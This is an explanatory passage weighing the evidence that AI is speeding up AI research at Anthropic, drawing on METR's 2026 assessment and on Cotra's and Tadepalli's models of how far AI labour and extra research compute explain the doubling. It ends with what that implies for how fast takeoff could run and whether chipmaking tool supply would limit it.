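The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and findings.

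The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

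METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But AI could not yet, on its own, contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, which is especially unfortunate for anyone interested in chips. A year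 is also too short for tool supply to have much effect, so the finding has little bearing on whether chips would limit a longer takeoff.

### How much of the acceleration needed more compute

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce a doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

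1. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.
2. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour must rise by the square of the acceleration, or 4- to 9-fold.
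3. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace for several months may take a labour gain of around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold from internal models, which fits this estimate and is well above the fourfold gain behind the 9% figure. A 12-fold gain would average 15% per ECI point if it came from an improvement of about 18 points. Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above the starting model, so the average reaches the threshold only if the newest internal models are no more than about 2 points better than Opus 4.8. Even if the average is below the threshold, the gain from the most recent points could be above it.

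Cotra's second step sets σ at 1, which assumes an answer to the dispute about compute. If σ were 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort, so AI labour alone could not produce a 2.5-fold acceleration in algorithms. Either labour can replace experiments fairly well, or Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues for the second explanation. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to expand their compute in proportion so that they can test the additional ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double progress with labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling both labour and compute would also double progress, and compute would account for 45% of the gain. Counting this compute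 separately lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

METR's finding about training compute does not settle the matter if much of the additional compute went to experiments or to running AI researchers. Companies can move compute to research quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again. Moving compute to research, like moving wafers from phones to AI, allows fast growth, but companies can run out of compute to move.

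The acceleration of 2025 and 2026 also happened while the supply of chips was growing very fast. METR's assessment is good evidence that AI can speed up research under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that research would keep accelerating if compute grew by only 25% a year.

If labour easily replaces compute, the acceleration could compound before new tools have any effect. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. All three paths for tool supply would produce the same amount of compute in that time. If labour and compute must grow together, the current acceleration should weaken once companies have moved most of their spare compute to research. Takeoff could then last long enough for tool deliveries to determine its speed.

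Companies could narrow this disagreement by running an experiment that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests, in which research teams receive randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. The paper also suggests a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone added nearly as much progress as doubling both, software could advance a long way on existing chips. If it added almost nothing, a shortage of chipmaking tools would slow software as well as hardware.
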